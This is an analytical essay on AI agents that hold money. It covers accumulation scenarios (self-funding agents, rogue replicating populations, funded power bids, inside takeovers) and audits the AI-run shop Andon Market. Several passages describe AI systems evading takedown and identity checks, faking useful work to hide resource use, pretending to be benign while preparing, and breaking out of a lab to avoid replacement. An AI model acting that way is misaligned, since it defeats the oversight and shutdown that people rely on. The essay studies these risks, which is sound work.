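# AI agents that handle money, and what accumulation scenarios would require of them

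## The scenario, the record and the two arguments drawn from them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools (a web browser, an email account, a means of payment, a computer for running code) to take many steps towards a goal without a person choosing each one. Since 2023, companies, researchers and hobbyists have let agents handle real money. These agents have run shops, raised funds for charity, traded, and held cryptocurrency, sometimes at a gain.

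Writers on AI risk were discussing what an AI system might do with its own resources well before any of this happened. In an accumulation scenario, an AI system gathers money without human authority and uses it to keep running, grow or gain power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, sorts the dangers of AI by cause. Most accumulation scenarios would fall under misalignment, in which the system pursues outcomes that conflict with what people intended. Deliberately releasing a money-making agent to do harm would fall under misuse. Money would help a system with both power seeking and autonomous replication (copying itself onto other machines), which the chapter lists as dangerous capabilities.

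### Why an AI might seek money

The usual argument starts with a chess robot. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that such a robot, built without special precautions, would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, all without greed or malice. In the talk that accompanied the paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described an intelligent system as anything that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal and however the system was built. The robot can't play chess while switched off, so being switched off is very bad for its goal. It also benefits from gaining space, time, energy and matter, because these would let it do more of nearly anything, including playing chess. Unless someone has included other people's welfare in the goal, nothing in the robot's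 calculation counts against taking resources from them.

Omohundro (2016) later summarized this in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, saying that if you want to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, you should try to get more resources. The point is that the same reasoning applies to other goals, such as proving theorems or selling snacks.

Money isn't on that list of resources, but a system could use it to buy servers and electricity, which already belong to others. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) names the ways a system might get what others hold, which are trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Trade is the only one that doesn't provoke conflict, and it is conducted with money. Money is also convenient because its holder needn't know in advance what it will need to buy.

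The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard name and form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resource acquisition. He paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together, the two theses imply that neither a harmless-sounding goal nor great intelligence guarantees harmless conduct.

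Bostrom's example of a modest goal that an agent could finish is making 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use further resources to check that there really are 32 and that all of them meet the specification, then check again. Suppose each extra check raises the probability of success by δ, and the agent counts the resources used as a loss of c on the same scale. It keeps checking as long as δ is greater than c. Because δ shrinks with every round, the agent eventually stops if c is above zero, but it never has a reason to stop if c is zero.

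So a great deal depends on c, as Bostrom knew. He wrote mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence that far exceeds any human at instrumental reasoning. He conceded that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may often have no good reason to invest anything in getting more, and that the same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He meant convergent aims in roughly the sense that filing a tax return is one for people, who feel no drive to do it but find it a sensible step towards most of what they want.

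Not everyone accepts the thesis, even for very capable agents. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources as such. The obvious reply is that resources matter because they put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, and a model can show a preference for actions that do this only if it includes them. Acquiring resources is especially hard to separate from keeping options open when the resource is money, because money is useful mostly for the options it gives its holder later.

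The instrumental argument is needed only when an agent with some other job starts gathering money for it. Many people have told agents to make money, and those agents already have a motive. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed AI systems that could pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. It deliberately covered only agents whose developers set the top-level objective, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and so supplied the motive themselves.

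### How an agent comes to hold money

A sponsor is the person or company that pays an agent's running costs, meaning everything its operation uses: models, servers, tools, fees and any human labour done for it. A custodian is the person or company that can move, freeze or withdraw the agent's money, or that legally owns it. One firm often fills both roles, but different parties can hold them. A sponsor might stop paying for the servers while the agent's funds stay where they are, or a custodian might seize the funds while someone else keeps the servers running.

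The simplest way to give an agent access to money is a company card. Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents in real businesses, gave an agent named Luna a corporate credit card, a phone number, an email address and internet access, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna can spend money with the card, but the company can cancel it and owns whatever Luna buys with it.

A second route is a bank account in someone's name. Banks require proof of identity to open an account ("know your customer", or KYC, checks), and an agent has no legal identity, so it acts through a customer's login. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources inside several banks, that agents are already doing this and that some appear to have acted independently of their users' instructions. Some banks have blocked outside agents,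 and many are trying to limit them to read-only access. On Engadget's reading of US law, customers who hand over their passwords would probably not get their money back, because the law treats the transfer as the customer's own voluntary act.

An agent can cause trouble by this route without being malicious. The security analyst Jake Williams, quoted in Scripps News' *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks*, described a "rogue" agent as one that carries out its assigned task in a way its developer or deployer didn't anticipate.

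The third route is a crypto wallet, a cryptocurrency account. Whoever holds its private key, a secret number, can spend from it, and software can hold that number as well as a person can. Qu and colleagues emphasize that, unlike with a bank account, control depends on possession of the key, with no verified human identity attached, and that no administrator of the currency's basic protocol can switch a wallet off.

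An agent with a wallet may still have a custodian, since the developer who sets up the wallet may keep a copy of the key. Qu and colleagues describe three possible arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself. In the first, each copy keeps its own wallet and all its revenue. In the second, all the copies share one wallet that the developer sets up, and the developer can stop them by withdrawing the funds. In the third, each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus, as a kind of tax, into a wallet shared with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the second and third arrangements to come first because they pay the developer.

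### The cases

The record is the short list of publicly documented cases in which agents have held, spent or earned real money. In 2023 people gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, small budgets and carried out its business plans by hand. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, managed a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. In the Agent Village, a public experiment in which several agents work side by side, the agents raised money for charity. In Project Vend, Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models) and Andon Labs put a Claude agent in charge of a small office shop. Andon Labs then gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease in San Francisco and the goal of turning a profit, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports. The resulting shop is called Andon Market. Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona,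 and Willison (2026) relays some of Mona's odder purchases in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Attackers have also emptied the wallets of some crypto agents.

The same fact in these cases can sound like a milestone or a stunt. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed them and hired two full-time workers. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, in Fortune (2026), speaks of businesses with zero human "decision-makers". But Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. It is accurate to say that an AI hired two people, and also that a company hired them on the advice of its software. Each of the two arguments below starts from one of these descriptions.

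### The argument from failure

F1. Agents with real money to manage have earned little, have worked under human custody, and have been easy to cheat.

F2. Accumulation scenarios need the opposite: an agent that earns well, escapes human custody and withstands people who try to cheat it.

F3. If agents were close to that, the record would show it.

Therefore the danger is remote.

F1 is a claim about events, and its defenders can cite plenty of them. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a reporter's account that Andon Market had no customers and was losing money fast. It also describes a vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated its agent into giving away the entire stock. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) adds that the manipulation didn't take long.

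F2 is a claim about the scenarios, and it may be true of some and not others. For instance, an agent that steals does not need to be good at running a shop.

The inference depends on F3, which is easy to overlook. F3 assumes that people would try the experiments in which a capable agent could succeed, using models good enough to succeed, and that the rest of the world would hear about it. That seems reasonable for a shop with a press office, but it's much less obvious for an agent that gathers money without permission, since publicity could lead someone to stop it.

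### The argument from precedent

P1. Agents already hold, spend and gain money.

P2. What they still lack is a matter of degree, and the shortfall is shrinking.

P3. A capable agent would have both a motive and an opportunity to accumulate.

Therefore the danger is near.

Qu and colleagues come closest to making this argument in full. They call self-funding agents a "near-term possibility" because the parts already exist separately: wallets that software can control, cloud servers that software can rent, online work that pays, and agents that can revise their own code. They acknowledge that there is limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long periods in realistic conditions, and that the difficulty of earning enough helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. But they argue that this difficulty delays such agents without ruling them out, because an agent need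 only be profitable in some narrow line of work, or only some of the time, and falling costs will widen the range of work that pays.

P2 contains two claims, and someone could accept one and reject the other. The first is that the shortfall is shrinking, which can be measured. Andon Labs' founders expect it to shrink. They told KTVU that Luna's forecast of a profit within three months was unlikely to come true, but that they were optimistic because they expect AI models to get a lot better. The second claim is that the shortfall is one of degree, which is harder to establish. A shop that goes from losing money to breaking even has moved along a scale, but an agent that spends from its sponsor's card may not be on the same scale as an agent that nobody can cut off. Better models alone don't settle whether it is.

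P3 relies more on theory than on cases. The motive comes either from instrumental convergence, subject to Bostrom's and Gallow's qualifications, or from a developer who asks for revenue. The shops don't show which source is responsible, because their sponsors instructed the agents to make a profit from the start. The opportunity comes from wallets and the services that accept payment from them.

F1 and P1 are compatible, since an agent can hold $100,000 and lose it. Most of the disagreement is about F3 and P2, which concern what a small set of cases would reveal and what kind of gap remains. Someone could therefore accept every factual claim in both arguments and still be unsure whether the danger is near.

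### Five measures

Judging whether agents are "close" to the scenario or "far" from it requires more than one scale, because an agent can be well advanced in one respect and have made no progress in another.

Earning means net surplus, which is revenue minus the full cost of running the agent and its business, whoever pays. If a sponsor pays for the model and that cost isn't counted, the agent looks more profitable than it is. Scale is the amount of money the agent has compared with what a scenario would need, and it matters whether the agent earned that money or was given it. Persistence is continued operation after a sponsor, host or account is withdrawn. Independence is freedom from custodians. An agent with a large sum in its wallet does well on scale but badly on independence if its developer keeps the key.

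Robustness is resistance to manipulation and to the agent's own mistakes. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro counted a system as exploited when it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. He argued that adversaries have every incentive to look for such weaknesses and take the money, and he thought a system able to improve itself would work to remove them. The agent running the newsroom vending machine faced such adversaries and gave away its stock. Defenders of the argument from failure would say this is how agents behave with money, while defenders of the argument from precedent would call it an early result from agents that are improving.

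## What accumulation scenarios require

Premise F2 is that a dangerous agent must earn well, escape custody and resist cheats. Testing it is easier if we separate four scenarios that people often confuse. First, a single agent might earn enough to cover its own costs. Second, such agents might multiply. Third, an AI might use money to fund a bid for power. Fourth, an AI might take over with hardly any money of its own, because it already runs on its developer's computers or because people hand it control.

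An AI that buys its way to power needs thousands of times as much money as an agent that covers its own server bill, and it faces opponents who would never notice the smaller agent. These differences are easy to overlook because the self-funding agent sounds like an early stage of the more powerful one.

### An agent that pays its own way

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts online without continued human involvement. Such an agent has four properties. Operational independence means it uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services without real-time oversight. Resource autonomy means it gets and spends enough money or computing credit to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move, copy or restart itself on other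 machines, so no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it changes its strategies or tools when conditions change.

An agent that merely pays its own way needs operational independence and resource autonomy, and could do without the rest for a while. Money pays its bills and nothing more. The condition for this is

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here R is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a week, and E[R] is its expected value, meaning the average over all the ways the week might go, weighted by how likely each is. C_op is the cost of operating for the same week, and it has five parts:

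- C_inf is the cost of inference, which means running the language model itself.
- C_tool is the cost of outside tools and paid software services.
- C_cloud is the rent for servers and storage.
- C_tx is the fees on cryptocurrency payments.
- C_retry is the waste from failed attempts, which the agent pays for whether or not anything comes of them.

Qu and colleagues cite two figures that allow a rough comparison of an agent's earnings with its running costs. The AI company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or about $168 for a week of continuous work and $8,760 for a year. A developer named Benavides reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. If that agent had run non-stop at MiniMax's price, it would have had about $32 left for all other expenses. That is close to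 break-even, but the earnings figure comes from a single developer's account of a good week.

An agent can meet the condition and still run out of money, because the condition is about averages. For example, an agent might cost $168 a week to run and have a 10% chance each week of earning $3,000, otherwise earning nothing. Its expected revenue is $300 a week, well above its costs. But if it starts with savings for three weeks, it has a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of running out of money before its first payment. Qu and colleagues allow for this by having the agent keep reserves, which must come from earlier surplus earnings or from someone else.

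The formula also has no term for money that someone tricks the agent into giving away. If we add one, the agent with $32 to spare can afford to lose $32 a week. Robustness also gets harder as the agent gets richer, because far more people would attack a wallet with $500,000 in it than one with $50.

An agent that only breaks even has about as much power as a freelancer who just covers the rent. The danger is mostly in how it might earn that money. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent looking for steady revenue could discover that spam or phishing pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended that, and would keep refining whatever worked. They expect good alignment training to make this less likely but not to rule it out.

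### A population that grows

In this scenario money pays for copies. A group of agents survives as a lineage, even while people shut down individual members, if

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which working copies come online and λ_takedown is the rate at which hosts, platforms or governments remove them. Suppose that each agent launches a copy every ten days on average, and lasts twenty days before someone stops it. The population then grows by about 5% a day and doubles every two weeks, so a thousand agents become a hundred thousand in about three months. If agents last only eight days, the population dwindles to nothing, however clever each of them is.

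This condition is connected to the break-even one because copies cost money, and an agent that only breaks even can't pay for a second copy. If a copy costs $500 to set up and an agent earns $5 a day after expenses, it can launch one every hundred days, so the average agent must survive more than a hundred days for the population to grow. Agents that run on stolen computers avoid this constraint, but they give the owners a reason to look for them.

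A lineage of copies with a healthy average growth rate could still end suddenly. If all the copies rent from the same cloud company, or share a weakness that someone learns to exploit, a single decision could remove most of them in an afternoon.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) tells a full story of such a population. It is a variant of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress. In Ånestrand's version, somebody releases a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026 for anyone to download. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others send it out on purpose with some cryptocurrency to get started and instructions to copy itself. By November there are about 100,000 "rogue" instances. About 70% of them exist only to earn money, legally or not, 20% wage cyberwar for governments, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3% set out to do harm.

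The money-makers spend most of their earnings on more computing power. Many also send a share to anonymous accounts belonging to the people who launched them. Ånestrand still calls these agents rogue because nobody can control them any more, even if they follow their original instructions. They dominate partly because they start with more and partly because they pursue only money.

At a dollar an hour, 100,000 agents would cost $876 million a year to run. Each agent would still cost $8,760, but together they would have to find buyers for $876 million worth of goods or services, and each new agent would compete with the existing ones for the easiest work. Ånestrand expects bottlenecks to slow the growth eventually, at a level he calls saturation. In his scenario, the population still reaches about a million early in 2027, after a stronger model called Agent-2 leaks.

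In the scenario, the model leaks after a cloud company notices several accounts paying in cryptocurrency for unusually heavy computing and guesses that a very capable AI is behind them. Reporting this would probably mean losing the equipment without compensation, so either the company or one of its employees copies the model and sells access to it. Governments then require strict identity checks from cloud companies, over the objections of those that profit from rogue customers. Many agents get round the checks by hacking, stealing identities, or paying people to help. Detection doesn't automatically count towards λ_takedown, because whoever detects the agent must also want to stop it.

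Mid-2026 has passed without any publicly known wave of this kind. This is evidence against Ånestrand's dates, but much weaker evidence against the mechanism, because he said the wave depended on the open release of a good enough model.

### Why one level does not bring the next

Qu and colleagues divide the route to full self-sovereignty into four levels. At Level 1 an agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment, and can shut it down by withdrawing them. At Level 2 it controls its own funds and breaks even. At Level 3 it also copies itself faster than others remove the copies. At Level 4 it also adapts by monitoring its profits, failures and bans, proposing, testing and deploying changes to its own code or strategy, and undoing those that make things worse.

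A different party can stop the agent at each level, and getting past one party doesn't get the agent past the others. Reaching one level does make the next easier to some extent, since money helps with copying.

To go from Level 1 to Level 2, an agent needs customers who will pay more for its work than the work costs. Better tools help only if it has such customers. To go from Level 2 to Level 3, it needs somewhere else to run. Even if an agent has a million dollars in its wallet, whoever owns the machine it runs on can switch it off, leaving the money in the wallet but the agent unable to spend it. To avoid this, the agent has to find a new host that will accept it as a customer, and move its keys, memory and instructions there before the old host acts.

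Going from Level 3 to Level 4 requires agents that earn money in different ways. If a thousand copies of an agent all earn money the same way, one change in a platform's rules can ruin all of them. Qu and colleagues note that most of today's partly independent crypto agents depend on a single source of income, usually the launch of a meme coin (a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly as a joke or a gamble). Letting agents rewrite themselves is not enough to make them adapt, because self-modifying agents often break things that used to work.

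The levels don't have to come in this order. Botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have secretly taken over, persist by spreading faster than defenders can clean them up, and the infected machines' owners pay for the electricity. An AI that spread this way would have the persistence of Level 3 without the earnings of Level 2. So a record of agents failing to turn a profit is evidence about whether they could persist by earning money, but much less about whether they could persist by spreading.

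### A bid for power that money pays for

In the next scenario, the one most people have in mind when they talk about an AI getting rich, the AI uses money to get the things that give it power. Bostrom discussed this scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014), and a reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 8*, lists the six "superpowers" he thought most useful to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. They are strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, economic productivity, and improving its own intelligence. Economic productivity is on the list because the AI could spend what it earned on the takeover.

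Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of global civilization combined can do in that area. An AI that traded slightly better than the best hedge fund would fall far short. Making money is also only one of the six superpowers, and it overlaps with hacking, since the guide mentions money among the things an AI could steal that way. In Bostrom's example of a takeover, the AI first becomes good at improving itself, then prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and finally acts in the open. Funds would matter most during the secret preparation.

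Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is more specific about what an AI might buy. It could buy computing power to run more copies of itself, run them faster, or train new systems. It could pay people, including some willing to break the law, to act for it in the physical world. It could also gain influence through lobbying or by backing political candidates. But Carlsmith notes that an AI could get most of these in other ways, such as by hacking into computers or by using promises, persuasion or threats to get people's help. In his view, how much money an AI could get depends on where it starts, what it can do, and who is competing with it.

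Paying people is the least exotic requirement. Agents can already hire people for physical tasks through RentaHuman, a platform that Qu and colleagues point to. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has imagined an AI running on stolen computers and paying people to wear special gloves, so it could give them live feedback as they worked and collect data from their movements. He added that he wasn't endorsing that future.

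Computing power is easier to price. Suppose that a rogue AI rents 1,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, at $2 an hour each. Running them for all 8,760 hours in a year would cost about $17.5 million. At that rate, the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave Luna would last 50 hours. The $2 is an assumption, since prices vary with the chip and the contract, and each extra dollar in the hourly price adds about $8.8 million a year.

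What the AI would get for $17.5 million depends on the model it runs. In the blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky assumed that a human-level AI would need about 10^14 calculations per second to run and about 10^30 calculations to train. He adapted these figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, though his running requirement is about a tenth of her central estimate. If each of the 1,000 rented processors performed 10^15 calculations per second with no wasted capacity, together they could run 10,000 human-level AIs at $1,750 a year each. With Cotra's central estimate, they could run 1,000. Training one such AI from scratch would take the same processors more than 30,000 years. On these assumptions, a rogue AI that had a copy of a good model could afford to run many copies long before it could afford to build a stronger successor.

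Spending on this scale is hard to hide. Carlsmith notes that activities such as manufacturing and technological research can require infrastructure that people would notice, and that governments, banks and computing centres will have some monitoring. As an example of an easily corrected problem, he imagines a lab that notices its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the AI down.

Great wealth would also attract opposition. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about an AI that trades its way to trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would sooner close the stock markets, or make every buyer turn up in person and sign on paper, than let a single player own so much. That seems broadly right, because money is useful only while other people accept it. An AI could probably spend a billion dollars through front companies, but sellers and governments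 might well refuse its money once they knew what it was for.

The main objection to this scenario is that lawful firms would outspend any rogue AI. They can borrow, sign long contracts, build their own data centres and sell openly to anyone, while a rogue AI has to find suppliers who don't ask questions and put some of its effort into hiding. To stay dangerous, it would have to improve as fast as the leading developers' models with a small fraction of the computing power. Ånestrand largely accepts this. In his story, the rogue AIs of late 2026 can make only minor improvements to themselves and remain well behind the leading labs' internal models. Defenders also have AI, and Carlsmith expects them to be much better at spotting and containing misbehaving systems by the time those systems are capable enough to matter.

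I think the objection succeeds against an AI that has to win a race.

The objection that AI agents couldn't out-earn large companies is much weaker if the agents only have to survive or stay hidden. A population that covers its costs doesn't need to be richer than Google, just as a fraudster doesn't need to be richer than a bank. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes an AI with no deadline that first accumulates resources, builds trust and embeds itself in society.

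This reply needs a further step in which the hidden AI becomes powerful, because survival alone isn't a catastrophe. Waiting may not help the AI, since the lawful firms keep growing too, but it would help if those firms slowed down. Karnofsky considers a world where people deliberately limit human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers. A single AI could then hack into some servers, recruit a few human allies, make money and rent more machines, while looking like a group of people running a trading business. He thinks such a world might be more dangerous in many ways, because the escaped AI would have little competition for the unused computers.

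### Takeovers that need little money

In Karnofsky's main scenario, by contrast, the AIs would not need to earn their first server, because their developer would already have paid for the computers they run on. He uses figures of 10^30 calculations to train a human-level AI and 10^14 per second to run it. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. A company that had just trained such an AI could therefore use the same computers to run about 300 million copies for a year.

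The AIs would still want what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place to run servers and build equipment where people couldn't shut them down. Human allies could rent one for them. Or the AIs could exploit security holes in the company's own servers and fake signs of useful work, so that the company kept paying for machines the AIs were using for themselves. In this scenario, the AIs use money late, to expand a base they already have.

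*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique by a self-described non-specialist, questions whether anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or find a use for them outside certain sectors. Its author still finds the takeover plausible and doesn't think it depends on having that many workers.

People might also hand control to AI. Carlsmith argues that nobody will knowingly deploy an AI that is obviously useless or badly behaved, so the systems to worry about are those that do well in tests. He compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines or business strategies in return for food and entertainment. Even if everyone knew the chimps might someday seize power, he argues, somebody would use them to make a billion dollars, and competitors who refused would fall behind. Grey and Segerie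 describe related systemic risks that arise as AI spreads through the economy, without any single actor intending them.

Earnings matter in this scenario because when an AI makes money for its owner, the owner gives it more to do. A shop agent that turned a steady profit, obeyed its custodian and never tried to open its own wallet would score low on independence, but people would be likely to put it in charge of more shops.

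Ånestrand's story ends in a similar way. The AI that finally bargains with the superpowers is the successor of Agent-4, and doesn't come from the hundreds of thousands of AIs that make money. Agent-4 is a leading lab's most advanced model, and it breaks out of the lab's computers when it realizes that a safer model is about to replace it.

F2 is therefore roughly right about self-funding agents, except that they need only modest earnings. It is too strict about growing populations and funded bids for power, where theft can replace earning, and it is mostly wrong about takeovers from inside. The table gives the requirements for each scenario, assuming an agent costs $1 an hour and a processor costs $2 an hour.

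| Scenario | Earning | Scale | Persistence | Independence | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-funding agent | Revenue that covers costs, plus reserves for bad weeks | About $8,760 a year | Outlasts its sponsor, but may depend on one host | Controls its own funds | Loses less to cheats and mistakes than it has to spare |
| Growing population | Enough surplus to pay for copies, unless it steals computing power | About $876 million a year for 100,000 agents | Copies appear faster than others remove them | Many hosts and accounts, with no shared wallet that one person can empty | No single weakness that brings down every copy |
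| Funded bid for power | A large surplus, theft, or influence over rich people | About $17.5 million a year for 1,000 processors, and far more to train a stronger model | Survives determined opposition until its preparations are complete | Full control of its funds, or human allies who stay loyal | Withstands governments, rivals and other AIs |
| Takeover from inside | None for itself, though profits for its owner help | Little or none at the start | The owner provides it, for as long as the owner trusts the AI | Unnecessary until late | Passes the owner's tests and keeps its aims hidden |

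## Earning more than it costs to run

People who write that an AI agent is "making money" may mean several different things. An agent holds money when it can direct payments from an account, and spends it by making them. It receives money whenever the balance goes up, whether the money comes from a customer, a donor, a lender or a founder. It earns money only if it brings in a surplus after all costs, including those its sponsor pays. It accumulates money if it keeps that surplus and adds to it.

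Luna did most of these things within weeks of getting its shop. It held $100,000, spent some of it on painters, and took payments from customers. It also applied for a loan, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. An agent could do all of this and still run the shop badly. Truth Terminal, the chatbot with a crypto wallet, got rich on paper without earning most of the money, because people sent it tokens that then rose in price.

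The difference matters because a gift runs out. A dollar-an-hour agent could run for a year on $8,760, but then it would need another gift. An agent that earned even a dollar a day more than all its costs could keep running without one. Theft could also sustain an agent, but the shops and contests in the record are attempts at trade.

### Andon Market after five months

According to Observer, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for Luna's shop at $7,500 a month. That commits the company to $270,000 in rent, which the $100,000 budget could not cover without a lot of sales. NBC News reported that the company's staff also opened the shop's bank account and still approve significant purchases. Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's voice 13 days after opening, describes the agent approving orders for tinned seafood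 and greeting cards without human sign-off.

Some of Luna's decisions were strange. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (The Star, 2026) reported that it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and that it muddled the staff schedule so badly that the shop had to close for three days. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, when the usual price is $25. It also wrote an attendance policy and forgot it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

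The most recent full set of figures dates from September, about five months after opening. The German retail trade publication etailment (2026) reports that the shop had just over $60,000 left of its original $100,000, with revenue of about $20,000 and about $20,000 in model costs, which Andon Labs pays to Anthropic. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, saw the same $60,000 on monitors in the shop but wrote that revenue was far below the model costs. If that's right, etailment's figures slightly overstate the shop's performance.

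The shop took in $20,000 over 150 days, or about $133 a day. That is roughly a quarter of the $500 a day that Luna, its manager, estimated it needs, according to bzh.life. Revenue per trading day may be slightly higher, since the shop wasn't open every day, but it owes rent for closed days too. In the spring, Luna had told Observer's reporter to expect monthly revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, against costs of about $14,300. The September figures work out at $4,000 a month, so either sales fell once the novelty wore off or the estimate was too optimistic.

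The model bill was also $133 a day, so Luna would only have broken even if its rent, labor and candles had all been free. Its model use cost about $5.50 an hour, more than five times the dollar an hour that MiniMax advertises for its cheaper model. One likely reason is that Andon Labs' businesses run on several agents at once. Fortune describes a lead agent with sub-agents for buying, customer messages and deliveries.

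### Which costs the balance includes

The balance shown on the monitors in the shop can't have paid for everything, so its fall from $100,000 to $60,000 doesn't establish that Luna has lost $40,000.

If the shop's takings went back into the balance, Luna had about $60,000 to spend over the five months, with $40,000 from the budget and $20,000 from sales. Rent for those months was $37,500, which left $22,500 for two full-time workers. That is about $13 an hour each, below California's minimum wage, even if Luna spent nothing on stock or painters. If the takings went elsewhere, even less was left for wages. So at least some of the rent or wages must have come from another Andon Labs account. It was more likely the wages, because Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay whatever Luna does.

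A fairer account includes every cost, whoever paid it. The account below assumes that the workers earned $20 an hour and that Luna sold goods for twice what it paid for them, a common rule of thumb in gift shops.

| Five months at Andon Market | Amount | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20,000 | etailment |
| Rent | −$37,500 | Observer's monthly figure, times five |
| Wages for two full-time workers | −$34,700 | Assumed $20 an hour |
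| Model use | −$20,000 | etailment |
| Cost of the goods sold | −$10,000 | Assumed half the sale price |
| Result | −$82,200 | |

On these figures, the shop spent about five dollars for every dollar it took in. The table leaves out painters, shelves, unsold stock, electricity, payroll taxes and the time people at Andon Labs spend supervising Luna, so the true loss is probably larger. Assuming a different wage or markup would change the result by thousands of dollars, but no plausible assumption would produce a profit.

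Supervising Luna is a real cost, even though the shop isn't billed for it. The company had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law, according to etailment, and when Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the pay. A clerk named Felix told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, "It's almost like I'm running the store." A shop that had to buy all this help at market rates would need a human manager to do the job Luna is supposed to do.

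Luna's break-even estimate looks too low for the same reason. Rent plus two workers at $20 an hour comes to about $14,430 a month, close to the $14,300 that Luna gave as its total costs. Unless that is a coincidence, the estimate leaves out the cost of stock and of running the model. With all the costs in the table included, and half of each sale going to suppliers, the shop would need to sell about $1,230 of goods a day to break even, nine times what it was selling.

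The loss is weaker evidence about Luna's ability than its size suggests. New shops often lose money for a year or more, and Andon Labs didn't open an identical shop with a human manager, so nobody knows how a person would have done with the same rent and foot traffic. The founders also say they are testing what the agent can handle and aren't chasing retail margins. Still, the question here is whether an agent has paid its own way, and Luna hasn't, even if a talented human would have lost money too.

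At $8,000 a month, the remaining $60,000 would last until about spring 2027, or possibly longer, since some of the early spending was on set-up. The founders told Observer that they hope to keep Luna running for the full three-year lease. Unless sales improve enormously, Luna will last that long only if Andon Labs chooses to keep funding it.

### The profit that Luna was said to be making in April

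Two weeks after the shop opened, Axel Backlund, one of its founders, appeared to say that it was already profitable. Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, a local television report of 22 April, quoted him as saying "now she is making a profit". A day earlier, SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) had reported that the shop had not yet made a profit. A day later, Bloomberg Law published *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), and according to bzh.life's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the shop had lost about $13,000.

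These claims can't all be true in the same sense of "profit". Backlund may have meant that Luna was selling things for more than it had paid for them, which a shop can do and still lose money after rent. He may also have been speaking loosely on camera about a shop that had begun to make sales. But according to Observer's article, which also quotes Backlund, the shop isn't profitable, and Stan reported in August that it had made sales but no profit.

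Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes Bloomberg's April figure of $13,000 as money Luna had spent, which isn't necessarily money lost. If Luna pays $2,000 for books, the shop has $2,000 less in the bank but $2,000 worth of books, and it makes a loss only if nobody buys them or Luna has to mark them down. Much of the $13,000 probably went on furniture, painting and opening stock, so it's a poor measure of how the shop was trading, although it does show that the shop hadn't earned back what it cost to open.

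### A busy café that still lost money

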